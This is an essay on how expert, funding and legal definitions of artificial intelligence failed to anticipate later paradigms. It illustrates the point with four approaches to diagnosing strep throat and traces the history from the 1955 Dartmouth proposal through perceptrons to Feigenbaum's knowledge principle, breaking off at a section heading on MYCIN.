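# How Expert Definitions of Artificial Intelligence Missed Later Paradigms

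## What a definition of AI does and how it can fail

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the name of both a research field and the machines it produces, and neither has a definition that everyone accepts. John McCarthy and three colleagues introduced the name in 1955, in a proposal for a summer study at Dartmouth College. Since then, researchers, funding bodies and lawmakers have defined it repeatedly, often around the methods that were succeeding at the time. *Some Definitions of "Artificial Intelligence"*, by the computer scientist William Rapaport, collects examples from 1955 to 2019. They range from building machines for tasks that normally need human intelligence to studying agents that perceive and act. The effect of a definition's wording is easiest to see when the task stays the same and only the method changes.

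### One sore throat, four programs

A patient comes in with a sore throat. Antibiotics will help if the cause is group A streptococcus, a bacterium, but not if it is a virus. A laboratory culture takes a day or two to show which it is, so somebody has to make a judgment before then. Programmers can get a machine to make this judgment in four quite different ways.

People can write down what an expert knows as rules. For example, a specialist might assess a sore throat by counting one point each for fever, swollen glands at the front of the neck, pus on the tonsils, and the absence of a cough. With zero or one point, the doctor does not test for strep. With two or three, the doctor tests and prescribes antibiotics only if the test is positive. With four, the doctor tests and starts antibiotics at once. *Clinical Screening Tools to Diagnose Group A Streptococcal Pharyngotonsillitis* gives guidance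 in this form. A program that applies rules from human experts to the facts of a case is an expert system. MYCIN, a famous medical program of the 1970s, was one. Expert systems belong to symbolic AI, which treats intelligence as the manipulation of explicit symbols by explicit rules. Anyone can read the rules, and a doctor who disagrees with one can remove it.

They can instead start from records. Centor and colleagues, in *The diagnosis of strep throat in adults in the emergency room* (1981), took the symptoms and culture results of adults at one urban hospital and fitted a formula to them by logistic regression. This method gives each symptom a weight, adds the weights up and converts the sum into a probability. The computer picks the weights that best match the recorded results. The chance of a positive culture was 56% for patients with all four of the signs above, 32% with three, 15%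 with two, 6.5% with one and 2.5% with none. These figures lie almost exactly on the curve p = 1/(1 + e^(3.7 − n)), where n is the number of signs, so each further sign multiplies the odds of infection by about 2.7. Statistical learning is any method that estimates its behaviour from data instead of taking it from hand-written rules.

In this case, the expert's rules and the fitted formula are the same thing. The evidence for the four points came from 286 adults at a single emergency department, according to *Centor Validation*, and professional bodies now endorse the score as a rule for managing sore throats. A definition of AI that includes expert rules but not fitted formulas, or the reverse, would have to classify the score by its history, because it works the same way under either description.

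A neural network consists of many simple connected units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds them up and passes on the result. For a throat photograph, the numbers going in are the colour values of the pixels, and the number coming out is a probability of strep. To train the network, engineers feed it photographs with known diagnoses, and an algorithm measures each error and repeatedly adjusts every weight a little to reduce it. Deep learning uses networks with many layers of units. It is still statistical learning, but the scale changes its character. Centor's formula needs only a handful of numbers, while the throat classifier described in *Towards AI-Based Strep Throat Detection and Interpretation for Remote Australian Indigenous Communities* (Asokan, Truong and colleagues, 2025) has 28 million, and no engineer programmed it to look for pus.

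Hamdy, Arjoune and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Performance of a Deep Learning-Based Tool ("StrepApp") with Clinical Prediction Scores*, compared these statistical approaches on children from eight American clinics and emergency departments. They measured the chance that a tool ranks a randomly chosen infected child above a randomly chosen uninfected one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A modified version of Centor's score reached 0.60, a regression on the records of these 3,269 children reached 0.65, and a neural network that combined photographs with the clinical data reached 0.79. These results may overstate the network's advantage somewhat, because the team excluded from the image analysis children who had both cold-like symptoms and a positive test, and several of its members have an interest in a patent on the tool.

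The remaining approach uses a general-purpose model instead of a program built for strep. Such a model, also called a foundation model, is trained on broad data and can be put to many uses. Chatbots run on one kind, the large language model, so a doctor can type in a case and ask about it. *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Care* notes that, unlike earlier single-task classifiers, these models take in and produce ordinary text, and users can steer them by rewording the request, without retraining. Nguyen, Amin and colleagues (2025), in *GP or ChatGPT?*, gave six chatbots 24 written cases of infection, including sore throats. The chatbots diagnosed 92% to 100% of the cases correctly, and four family doctors 96% to 100%. Written cases are easier than real patients because someone has already done the examination. The chatbots were also poor on local detail, and none cited the right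 Norwegian guideline more than 13% of the time. But none of the six was built for this task. In a similar test reviewed in *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, a model with no special training identified every infected surgical wound and correctly ruled out infection in 86% of the uninfected ones.

In 1989, many people would have picked the rules as the one of the four that is AI. In *Is there a definition of AI?*, an online post from the University of Sussex, Aaron Sloman (1989) complained that people who knew nothing of computer vision, speech or robotics defined AI as if it were all expert systems. He had even seen AI defined in terms of one programming language, LISP. Clifford Johnson replied in the same discussion that data-processing professionals took the term to mean software built from long lists of if-then rules.

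### What hangs on the answer

A research field uses its definition to decide which topics belong in its syllabus and journals and which belong to other fields. If AI is defined as if-then rules, a lecturer can justify leaving neural networks out of an AI course, and a student can finish the course without learning about them.

Applicants use a funder's definition of AI to decide what to propose. Britain's Alvey Programme, a government research scheme of the 1980s, called the field "Intelligent Knowledge Based Systems", a label that Sloman thought silly. An engineer proposing a strep network would have had to wonder whether its numerical weights counted as knowledge.

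In a law, the definition of AI determines who has duties. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats a description of the definition in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, as one of the Act's "most consequential concepts", because a product outside it escapes the rules on AI systems. The same paper argues that phrases such as "machine-based" and "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" let a company arrange its product to fall outside the definition. Leaving a key term undefined can also cause problems. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was to govern "high impact systems" but left the meaning of that phrase to later regulations. The bill stalled and failed, and *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) counts the missing definition among the reasons. Paul Weitzel's *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examined one hundred laws, strategies and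 agreements on AI from 62 countries and international bodies and found that 32 contained no definition.

### Six kinds of definition

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) separates three things a rule can be based on: how a system is made, what people use it for, and what it can do. Many definitions are based on something else, such as a comparison with people, a description of inputs and outputs, or training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The table applies each kind to the sore throat. The example for training compute comes from *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), and the others come from Schuett's paper, which in its revised form includes proposals up to 2021.

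| Kind of definition | Example | Strep programs it covers |
|---|---|---|
| By technique | The European Commission's 2021 proposal: software built with a method on an attached list | Those whose method is on the list |
| By comparison | Marvin Minsky's, from the late 1960s: machines doing "things that would require intelligence if done by men" | All four |
| By function | The OECD's, from 2019: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set | All four |
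| By use | San Francisco's ban on facial recognition by the police | None; a similar rule for medical diagnosis would cover the three built for it |
| By training compute | California's Senate Bill 53: a "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations | At most the general-purpose model |
| By capability | Schuett's suggestion for very advanced systems: the ability to improve one's own performance repeatedly | At most the general-purpose model, and for reasons that have nothing to do with throats |

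Drafters often combine these. In Weitzel's hundred documents, 42 mention the outputs a system generates, 36 compare it with humans and 17 name particular techniques, with a good deal of overlap. Preferences also differ by profession. Krafft, Young and colleagues surveyed researchers and read policy documents for *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019), and found that researchers tended to favour definitions based on technical function, while policy-makers tended to favour comparisons with human thought and behaviour. They pointed out that the human comparison suited hypothetical future machines better than the ones then in use. ChatGPT came later, and a chatbot that reads a case history and offers a diagnosis fits the policy-makers' definitions far better than the systems of 2019 did.

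Definitions by comparison also have a standard that changes over time. Rapaport's list includes a suggestion, which Donald Michie reported in 1971, that AI is a collective name for problems we do not yet know how to solve by computer. Under this definition, Rapaport notes, a problem stops being AI once it is solved. Weitzel describes an experiment by Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin on the same tendency to change the standard. Participants read about either recent advances in AI or trees, then rated how essential various abilities are to being human. Those who had read about AI gave more importance to the abilities that machines lack.

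### Four ways to fail

A definition can be too narrow. Schuett tests for this, which lawyers call under-inclusiveness, by asking whether the definition leaves out cases that the rule was meant to cover. A definition that lists techniques leaves out any technique invented later. Less obviously, a definition that requires AI to achieve its goals leaves out a self-driving car that cannot reliably spot pedestrians, which is exactly the car a regulator should worry about. Weitzel thinks human-centred definitions are prone to this problem, because lawmakers care about powerful machines and use "human-like" as a stand-in for "powerful". The GPT-4 model of 2024 could not count the letters "r" in "strawberry" but did better than most people who sit the American bar exam. Anyone who judged it as they would a person who made that counting mistake would have greatly underestimated its abilities.

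A definition can also be too wide. By Weitzel's count, a quarter of the jurisdictions he surveyed have definitions that would cover a sundial or a dollar-store calculator. Sloman had earlier made the same complaint about Minsky's definition, because a child needs intelligence to do sums but a calculator does them without any. An overly wide definition is mostly harmless in a research field, but in a law it puts duties on people who pose no danger, and courts and officials then have to decide which parts of the law to take seriously.

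The third failure is to attach a rule to the wrong unit, and general-purpose models expose it. A duty that depends on use suits the strep network, because the network does one thing and an inspector can check whether it does that thing safely. A general-purpose model may get a question about a throat and then one about a loan, so its use changes with each request. Schwab and colleagues explain that this matters for safety because training fixes a model's abilities, every product built on the model inherits them, and no single product shows them all. Whether a model can produce sexual images of children, for instance, depends on its training data and safety tuning, but the images can appear wherever anyone can reach the model. Even so, in the twenty jurisdictions they mapped, prohibitions target what somebody does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do. The EU ran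 into this problem halfway through writing its AI Act and gave general-purpose models obligations of their own.

The last failure is harder to spot because the wording looks neutral. Suppose a hospital requires every diagnostic program to show the doctor the rules behind its advice. An expert system complies by printing them. The neural network has no such rules to print, only its 28 million weights, and Asokan and colleagues describe networks of this kind as black boxes. To address this, they added another model that writes notes on what is visible in the photograph, such as swelling or redness, but those notes do not record the calculation that produced the diagnosis. Only one technique can meet the hospital's requirement, so it excludes neural networks without mentioning them. The hospital may want that, but the requirement is a failure if its drafters assumed that all programs contain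 such rules because the ones they knew did.

### The objection from hindsight

An obvious objection is that people who define a field are describing it as it stands, not forecasting, so it is unfair to fault a 1985 committee for missing the deep learning of 2015. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, largely accepts this. Its recommendation on AI ethics gives no single definition, on the ground that one would have to change with the technology. Sloman also held that nobody should regard a definition of intelligence as final.

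The reply has some merit, because older definitions often still apply as worded. Schuett thinks existing definitions of AI clearly meet only one of six legal requirements, flexibility, and cites as evidence that some are decades old and still work. Minsky's definition easily covers all four strep programs. If neural networks fared badly in the years after he wrote it, the cause must lie in what people did under the name "AI", because his definition did not exclude them.

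But some definers do try to anticipate change. Schuett lists flexibility as a requirement because a legal definition should contain only elements that are unlikely to change soon, and choosing those elements requires a forecast. The Commission explained at length why its 2021 approach, including its list of techniques, was future-proof. The final Act dropped the list and uses the test of whether a system "infers" its outputs from its inputs. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) calls that wording future-proof too. It is unclear whether Centor's formula infers anything, and *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) examines that kind of case. Definers did not always need foresight, because the alternative was sometimes already visible. In the same 1989 post, Sloman noted that his own definition already had room for connectionism, the research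 tradition that builds intelligence from neural networks.

The harder problem is that the most durable definitions usually settle the fewest cases. Schuett argues that general definitions of AI are flexible but too vague for a court, while definitions by technique are precise but may not outlive the technique. Schuett thinks definitions by capability can be both precise and durable, but that seems optimistic. Schuett's example, whether a machine can physically move things, has a yes-or-no answer, whereas the ability to help somebody make a weapon comes in degrees, and Schuett doubts that anyone could define general intelligence precisely enough for a statute.

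A definition failed if it steered money, teaching or legal duties away from later techniques, not merely if it left them out. Showing this means finding the grant that went elsewhere, the course that omitted the subject, or the company that had no legal duty because its product fell outside the definition. The cause is hard to establish, since a funder may have refused neural networks simply because they performed badly at the time. A programme named after knowledge-based systems did no harm by its name if its officials funded neural networks anyway, but the name did harm if they rejected those applicants because a table of weights was not "knowledge".

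## 1955–1969: neural networks leave the definition

The earliest description of AI included neural networks. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (August 1955), by McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, called for a two-month, ten-man study of the subject the following summer. The study was based on the conjecture that people could, in principle, describe learning and all other features of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate them. The researchers hoped to find out how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves.

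The proposers listed seven topics: programming computers, the use of language, "Neuron Nets," the efficiency of calculations, self-improvement, abstraction, and randomness in creative thinking. Under "Neuron Nets," they asked how to arrange hypothetical neurons so that they form concepts. They wrote that a good deal of work already existed but that the problem needed more theory. They named researchers including Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who had published the founding paper on such networks in 1943, and two of the proposers, Marvin Minsky and Nathaniel Rochester. Minsky had built a machine that simulated learning in nerve nets and had written his doctoral thesis on them. Rochester, of IBM, had also simulated them. Claude Shannon, another proposer, had results on the design of machines that learn.

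The word "precisely" does not restrict the conjecture to programs made of explicit rules. The conjecture covers learning as well as the things learned, and a training procedure is an exact description of learning. An engineer can specify how a network should change after each mistake without being able to specify what a square looks like. A narrower view appears under language, one of the seven topics, where the proposers offered as a speculation that much of human thought consists of manipulating words by rules of reasoning.

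The proposal, which *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) quotes, also defined the problem of AI as getting a machine to act in ways that people would call intelligent in a human being. Minsky's 1968 definition, which *A brief history of AI* (2021) quotes in full, was similar. Neither definition mentions a method, so learning machines qualify under both. But both depend on opinions about which human activities require intelligence. Someone who thought recognising shapes didn't require intelligence, since animals do it too, could accept Minsky's definition and still dismiss a machine that did it.

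Minsky's wording stayed broad in the 1960s, but the range of work he chose to include narrowed. His 1961 paper *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* divided the field into five areas, including pattern recognition and learning. His 1968 definition comes from *Semantic Information Processing*, a book he edited. The chapters described in the Computer History Museum's entry on the book include one on a program that answers questions from stored facts, one on a program that solves problems stated in English, an essay by McCarthy on programs with common sense, and a paper on semantic memory, and none of these is about neural networks.

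### The Mark I Perceptron

In January 1957, a few months after the Dartmouth meeting, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt proposed a machine he called the perceptron. He wanted to build a brain model, partly as a research tool, and he expected such devices eventually to form concepts, translate languages, sift military intelligence and solve problems by inductive logic (quoted in Chauvet, 2018, *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*). The Dartmouth proposal also had forming concepts, using language and solving problems among its aims.

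The machine that Rosenblatt and his colleagues built at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, with money from the American military, was much more modest. It had a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs, according to the historian Thomas Haigh's *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. The *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) describes how it worked. Each photocell in the camera switched on when enough light fell on it. Random wiring connected the photocells to 512 association units, each of which switched on when its input reached a threshold that the operator could set from one to seven. An active association unit sent a signal to an output, called a response unit, and the strength of that signal was its weight. Only these weights could change, and small electric motors changed them.

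Training by error correction went like this:

1. The operator erased the old weights, which meant waiting about ten minutes for the motors to fall silent, and then placed a pattern such as a square in front of the camera.
2. The photocells switched on some of the association units. This part of the machine behaved in the same way however much training it had had.
3. Each response unit added up the weights of the active association units connected to it, and switched on if the total passed its threshold.
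4. If the response was right, the weights stayed as they were. If a response unit had stayed off when it should have come on, the motors raised the weight of every active association unit connected to it. If it had come on when it should have stayed off, they lowered those weights.
5. The operator showed the next pattern and repeated the process until the mistakes stopped.

The manual describes two other methods. In forced learning, the operator sets the correct response by hand, and the machine strengthens its connections to the active units without first producing an answer. In spontaneous learning, the machine sorts the patterns into classes without being given the answers.

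The perceptron had no programmed definition of a square. Its results were narrow but respectable for the time. Rosenblatt reported in 1960 that a perceptron with 1,000 association units could tell an X from an E perfectly after 20 examples if the letters were tilted by no more than 30 degrees. When the letters could appear at any angle, it reached 90% accuracy after 60 examples.

### Why one layer cannot compute "exclusive or"

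A small example shows what this kind of learning can and cannot do. Suppose a response unit has two inputs, each on (1) or off (0), with weights w₁ and w₂ that both start at 0. The unit switches on if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold θ, set here to 1.

The unit can learn "or", which means coming on when at least one input is on. When only the first input is on, the total is 0 and the unit wrongly stays off, so the rule raises w₁ to 1. When only the second input is on, the rule raises w₂ to 1 for the same reason. The unit is now correct in every case, since the total is 1 with one input on, 2 with both and 0 with neither.

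"Exclusive or" means switching on when exactly one input is on. Training begins in the same way, and after two corrections both weights are 1. When both inputs are then turned on together, the total is 2, so the unit wrongly switches on, and the rule lowers both weights back to 0. If the operator keeps repeating the three examples in this order, the weights repeat this cycle forever.

Rosenblatt's rule is not to blame for this. Mathematicians proved early on that if any weights give the right answers, error correction reaches such weights after a finite number of corrections. Here there are none to reach, because the four cases impose four conditions:

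- With neither input on, the unit must stay off, so 0 < θ.
- With only the first on, it must come on, so w₁ ≥ θ.
- With only the second on, it must come on, so w₂ ≥ θ.
- With both on, it must stay off, so w₁ + w₂ < θ.

The second and third conditions together give w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, 2θ is larger than θ, so the sum of the weights would have to be both above and below the threshold, which is impossible.

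Adding a unit that receives both inputs and has a threshold of 2 solves the problem. This unit comes on only when both inputs are on, and it connects to the response unit with a weight of −2. If w₁, w₂ and θ stay at 1, one input alone still gives a total of 1, but both inputs give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the response unit stays off. The Mark I might have contained such a unit by luck, if its random wiring had joined the right two photocells to an association unit with the right threshold. The machine's limits therefore depended on how much of the picture each association unit received input from.

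### What the 1969 book proved

Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert worked out those limits in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). They kept a single layer of adjustable weights, let the association units below it compute any function of their input points, and asked how many input points at least one unit would need for a given task. Some tasks need very few. Three points per unit are enough to decide whether a figure is convex, because a figure is convex if the midpoint of any two of its points also belongs to it.

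They proved that to compute parity, which means deciding whether the number of lit points is odd, some unit must be connected to every point in the picture. If the picture has n points and each unit is connected to at most k of them, one can average the weights over every rearrangement of the points without changing any answer, because parity depends only on how many points are lit. The total that arrives at the response unit then depends only on m, the number of lit points, and is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. (For example, a unit that fires only when two particular points are lit contributes in proportion to the number of lit pairs, m(m − 1)/2.) This total must be below the threshold when m is 0, above it when m is 1, below it when m is 2, and so on up to n, so it crosses the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can cross a fixed level at most k times, so k must be at least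 n. For two points, parity is "exclusive or". A 400-pixel camera would need some unit connected to all 400 pixels.

Minsky and Papert also proved that to decide whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece, some unit must take input from a number of points that grows without limit as the picture gets larger. These theorems are correct, and the limitation is serious because a network whose units must take input from the whole picture has lost the advantage of having many simple units.

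They proved nothing comparable about networks with several layers of adjustable weights. Their intuitive judgment was that the extension to more layers would be "sterile", and they called it an important research problem to confirm or reject this. In his lecture slides *The History of AI*, Haigh likewise notes that the book concentrated on one simple variety of network but was also critical of multi-level ones.

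Researchers knew before *Perceptrons* was published that neural networks with more than one layer could compute "exclusive or". Liu (2024), in *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks*, explains that the book therefore cannot have ended the field by revealing that they could not, as a popular story claims. McCulloch and Pitts had shown in 1943 that networks of threshold units can compute any logical function, and Minsky's 1954 thesis contained many networks designed to do so. Researchers knew that more layers would help, but they could not train them. Rosenblatt's machines mostly learned in the last layer and kept the first fixed, whereas the Stanford engineer Bernard Widrow trained the first layer and kept the second fixed. At the Stanford Research Institute, the head of the neural network group simulated one scheme after another by hand on squared paper, and none worked.

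The "exclusive or" network shows the difficulty. When its answer is wrong, the rule can correct the weights that lead into the response unit, but the fault may lie in the weights that lead into the extra unit. Because the extra unit is either on or off, a slight change to those weights usually doesn't affect the output, so the engineer can't tell which way to adjust them. Widrow later gave this as the reason his group never found a method. Backpropagation, which needs units that respond smoothly, eventually solved the problem, so Minsky and Papert's guess was wrong, though reasonable for 1969.

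Minsky thought their book had ended the research. He recalled that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared by 1969 and that the book "put a stop to those". Michael Arbib, who worked on brain models in the same period, disagreed and said that funding and fashion in computer science had moved to symbolic methods before the book came out. Liu's material supports Arbib. Nils Nilsson, who joined the Stanford Research Institute's network group, remembered a researcher there warning him in 1961, eight years before the book, that the work was "premature" and could damage his reputation. The field also lost people for reasons unrelated to mathematics. McCulloch and Pitts died in 1969 and Rosenblatt in 1971, while Widrow found a profitable use for a single artificial neuron in filtering noise.

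### Newell's list of choices

Allen Newell, who wrote the theorem-proving program Logic Theorist with Herbert Simon and John Shaw, would have put the break earlier than Minsky did. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, Newell (1983) described the field's past as about three dozen either-or choices, each roughly dated. Five of those that opened around 1955 lined up with one another, and the perceptron was on the opposite side from AI on all five.

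| Choice | Where AI settled | Where the perceptron stood | Newell's dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic or continuous systems | Programs that manipulate symbols | Weights that vary smoothly | From 1955, still open in 1983 |
| Problem solving or recognition | Games, theorems and puzzles | Shapes and letters | 1955–1965 |
| Psychology or neurophysiology | How people reason | How nerve cells connect | 1955–1965 |
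| Performance or learning | Programs that do a task | Machines that learn one | 1955–1965 |
| Serial or parallel | One step after another | Many units at once | 1955–1965 |

The choice between symbolic and continuous systems mostly explains why neural networks left the definition of AI. Newell argued that scientists who build theories from one class of systems develop intuitions that fit it, and can hardly compare their theories with those built from another. Symbolic programs suited chess and logic, while continuous systems suited recognition, so researchers' choice of tools largely determined which problems they worked on. Neural networks do little except multiply and add, but Newell recalled that AI researchers were proud of writing programs that contained no multiplications.

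The AI group also came to see pattern recognition as intellectually trivial beside proving theorems. The other side replied that reasoning was easy to automate, and that the abilities people share with animals were the hard and fundamental part. Newell called this a myth, but machines took so long to see and hear well that there seems to have been a good deal of truth in it. The two sides were disputing which things require intelligence, a question Minsky's definition left open.

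The two groups then split into different departments and conferences. Until the early 1960s, by Newell's account, everybody who worked on mechanical theories of mind knew everybody else's research and went to the same conferences. By 1965 the researchers working on continuous systems were mostly in electrical engineering departments, and the AI researchers were in computer science. In 1971 the organisers of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, meeting in London, decided to stop accepting papers purely on pattern recognition, which Newell thought merely reflected the existing split. He found the split peculiar, because by almost any account the two should have been a single field. He remembered people objecting in the 1960s that machines might solve problems but could never really learn, even though researchers in another department were working on learning machines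 at the time.

Newell warned readers that he was "a partisan" in some of this history, that his dates were approximate, and that an issue is not strictly a cause. His dating still deserves some trust, since he belonged to the winning side and did not credit its victory to a decisive refutation of the losers. His list of issues includes no dispute over the definition of AI. The field's boundary moved as people chose tools and problems, without any change in the definitions.

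The name "artificial intelligence" may have helped exclude neural networks from the start. Haigh's *Artificial Intelligence: The History of a Brand* quotes McCarthy's later explanation that he invented the name partly to escape association with cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals, and with its leading figure, Norbert Wiener. According to Newell, cybernetics favoured continuous systems and looked to the nervous system for ideas. McCarthy was thus distancing himself from the tradition closest to neural networks in the same proposal that listed them as a topic.

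### Expelled, or never a member

Historians disagree about what to call this. Haigh, in his column for Communications of the ACM, describes an expulsion. Rosenblatt was at first as prominent as Simon, Newell, Minsky and McCarthy, who are now remembered as the field's founders. By the mid-1970s he was dead, Newell and Simon had put symbol processing at the centre of AI, and Minsky had helped take apart Rosenblatt's legacy. Researchers had, in Haigh's words, "redefined" the scope of AI "to exclude connectionism", which pushed it out of most computer science departments. Chauvet goes further and describes an internal war between two research programmes, in which the 1969 book dealt the fatal blow to Rosenblatt's idea. A recent history, *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025), assumes that both camps belonged to AI from the outset and names McCulloch and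 Rosenblatt among its early researchers.

Many researchers of the 1950s and 1960s thought of themselves as working on pattern recognition or machine learning, and much of their work took place in engineering schools. In *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, Aaron Mendon-Plasek (2023) argues that they formed a largely distinct community rather than a branch of AI, and that historians have paid little attention to what machine learning meant to them before the 1980s. He explains that in the early 1950s they came to see learning programs as a way to act when the causes at work were unclear or unknown. A researcher with that aim does not need a theory of human reasoning and may not care whether anyone calls the result intelligent. If he is right, the AI group had much less to exclude, because these researchers were largely separate from AI already.

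The disagreement is partly about whether there was ever a single field from which neural networks could be excluded. The Dartmouth list and Newell's memory of common conferences suggest that there was. But Rosenblatt presented the perceptron as a brain model, and he did not need the AI group's approval to get military money. Mendon-Plasek's own evidence, in *Mechanized Significance and Machine Learning*, supports both sides. He finds two crises in pattern recognition by the 1960s. Its researchers could not compare one another's systems properly, and they could not explain what made their subject a discipline of its own. The second crisis suggests that they were not secure in a separate field, since people who are do not usually have that problem.

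The two accounts are fairly compatible if the split between the research communities is separated from the change in what "artificial intelligence" covered. The communities had different origins and would probably have parted anyway. But the name covered neural networks in 1955, and within two decades it no longer did. Networks had also lost their place in the field's main conference and textbooks. In *From algorithmic thinking to thinking machines*, Pasquinelli argues that the history of AI rests on competing models of intelligence and never on a single definition. This describes the 1950s well but the early 1970s less well, because by then the name covered only one of the competing models.

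The immediate harm may have been small. Rosenblatt's last big machine, Tobermory, was built for speech recognition and had 12,000 weights, which filled an entire room. The strep classifier described earlier has 28 million. Minsky thought that a network might need thousands or millions of neurons to do anything interesting, and he could not afford to build one. Liu concludes that even with backpropagation, researchers could have made little with the computers of the 1970s, and that the delay was a personal tragedy for Rosenblatt and Widrow but hardly one for neural networks. This argument is persuasive for the 1970s but less so for the 1980s, when computers were much faster and students were learning AI from textbooks that no longer mentioned networks.

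## 1970–1991: AI as encoded knowledge

By the mid-1970s AI researchers had a theory that justified leaving neural networks out. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented it in October 1975 in their lecture for the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science. They called it the physical symbol system hypothesis. The printed version of the lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), states that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

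A symbol here is a physical pattern, such as a group of bits in a computer's memory. Symbols join into larger structures called expressions, and the system has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if having the expression lets the system affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. The system can interpret an expression that designates a process if it can carry out that process, as a computer does when it runs a stored program. Newell and Simon also required that a symbol can designate any expression, that the system can create and modify any expression, and that it can hold a practically unlimited number of them. A computer running LISP, the language McCarthy designed for manipulating lists of symbols, comes very close to meeting the definition.

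Newell and Simon claimed that a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligence, by which they meant the range of intelligent behaviour that people have. "Sufficient" meant that any physical symbol system, if it is large enough, can be organised further to show general intelligence. "Necessary" meant that any system that shows general intelligence will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system.

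Unlike the sufficiency claim, the necessity claim implies that a machine that is not a physical symbol system can never be generally intelligent, however well it recognises letters. Rosenblatt's perceptron does not qualify as a physical symbol system because it had adjustable weights but no means of building new structures out of them, and a larger machine of the same design would not qualify either.

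The hypothesis allows for brains. As Haigh explains in his slides, Newell and Simon regarded neurons, real or simulated, as one possible medium for a symbol system, and a thinking person was one of their examples. They ruled out intelligence that has no symbols at any level. A supporter of neural networks could not reconcile them with the hypothesis just by pointing out that any network can be simulated on an ordinary computer, which is a symbol system. Newell and Simon said explicitly that they were claiming more than that a universal computer can run anything. On their account, the intelligent machine itself has to be a symbol system.

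Newell and Simon's evidence that symbol systems were sufficient for intelligence was twenty years of programs that solved puzzles, played chess and answered questions. Their evidence that such systems were necessary came from psychology, where models built from symbols matched what people said while thinking aloud about a problem. They also counted "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" as evidence. They considered behaviourism and Gestalt psychology as rivals and found both too vague to turn into a program. They did not mention neural networks there, although researchers had specified these precisely, including their weights and thresholds. The absence of rivals is weak evidence for necessity, given that the main AI conference had stopped accepting pure pattern recognition papers four years earlier. But networks were a poor competitor in 1975, since nobody knew how to train more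 than one layer.

Newell and Simon called the hypothesis empirical and said it could be false. They compared it with the germ theory of disease, which has many exceptions and only tells doctors what kind of cause to look for. That comparison supports a weaker claim than theirs, because they said a physical symbol system was "necessary" for general intelligent action, which allows no exceptions.

### The knowledge principle

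Edward Feigenbaum, a student of Simon's who had moved to Stanford, was more interested in the knowledge behind intelligence than in its form. From 1965 his group built Dendral, a program that works out the structure of a molecule from its chemical formula and instrument readings. Feigenbaum (1977) recalled in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* that ten years earlier, people usually said it sounded like good chemistry but asked what it had to do with AI. Researchers were then looking for general methods of reasoning, and a program full of facts about one subject hardly seemed to count as AI, though this approach went on to dominate the field in the 1980s.

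His group's answer became the knowledge principle, which Lenat and Feigenbaum stated in full in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987). The principle is that a system performs a task at a high level mainly because of the specific knowledge it can use, such as facts, concepts, models and rules of thumb about its subject. They stressed "specific" because they thought only a small part of this knowledge would carry over to other subjects without losing most of its power.

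Dendral supplied their best evidence. For the formula C₂₀H₄₃N, the number of structures left to consider fell as the group added chemical knowledge:

| Knowledge in the program | Possible structures |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space only | 42,867,912 |
| Plus how many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Plus rules of thumb for reading a mass spectrum | 1,284,792 |
| Plus basic chemical theory | 1,074,648 |
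| Plus rules for reading nuclear magnetic resonance data | 1 |

Achieving the same reduction with hardware would require a computer 43 million times faster. Even that would not help much with harder problems, because the number of possibilities often grows exponentially with the size of a problem. Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that faster machines only cut the search time by a constant factor, while knowledge can slow the growth itself. Feigenbaum also argued that expertise can't consist mainly of a general power of reasoning, because a chess master is unlikely to be an expert algebraist as well.

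The principle also had practical appeal. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that 50 to 1,000 if-then rules were enough for competence in many useful tasks, and that about the same number more would take a program much of the way to full expertise.

The knowledge principle does not exclude neural networks, because a network might hold knowledge in its weights. Lenat and Feigenbaum excluded them through two further claims. They thought much of a system's knowledge had to be explicit, so that other rules could check and correct it. They also thought a program that starts with little knowledge can learn only slowly, so people would have to write the first large store by hand before the machine could learn by reading and, later, by making its own discoveries. They mocked the hope of a shortcut in a list of wishes that included "If only our neural net were big enough". They added that parallel machines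 would not speed up most difficult work, just as a million people could not cure cancer in a fifth of a second.

The claim about learning failed. Engineers have since trained networks from random weights on enormous amounts of text, and these networks contain far more knowledge than anyone typed into a rule base. This seems to support the knowledge principle itself, since having a great deal of knowledge turned out to matter. Lenat and Feigenbaum also listed tasks where their principle might not apply, including perception and movement. These were largely the tasks that pattern recognition researchers had kept working on after they left the field. Lenat and Feigenbaum also restated Newell and Simon's hypothesis with the word "sufficient" but not "necessary", and called it an article of faith. By 1987, two leading advocates of encoded knowledge had dropped the claim that formally ruled out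 other routes, but they still rejected those routes.

### How MYCIN worked

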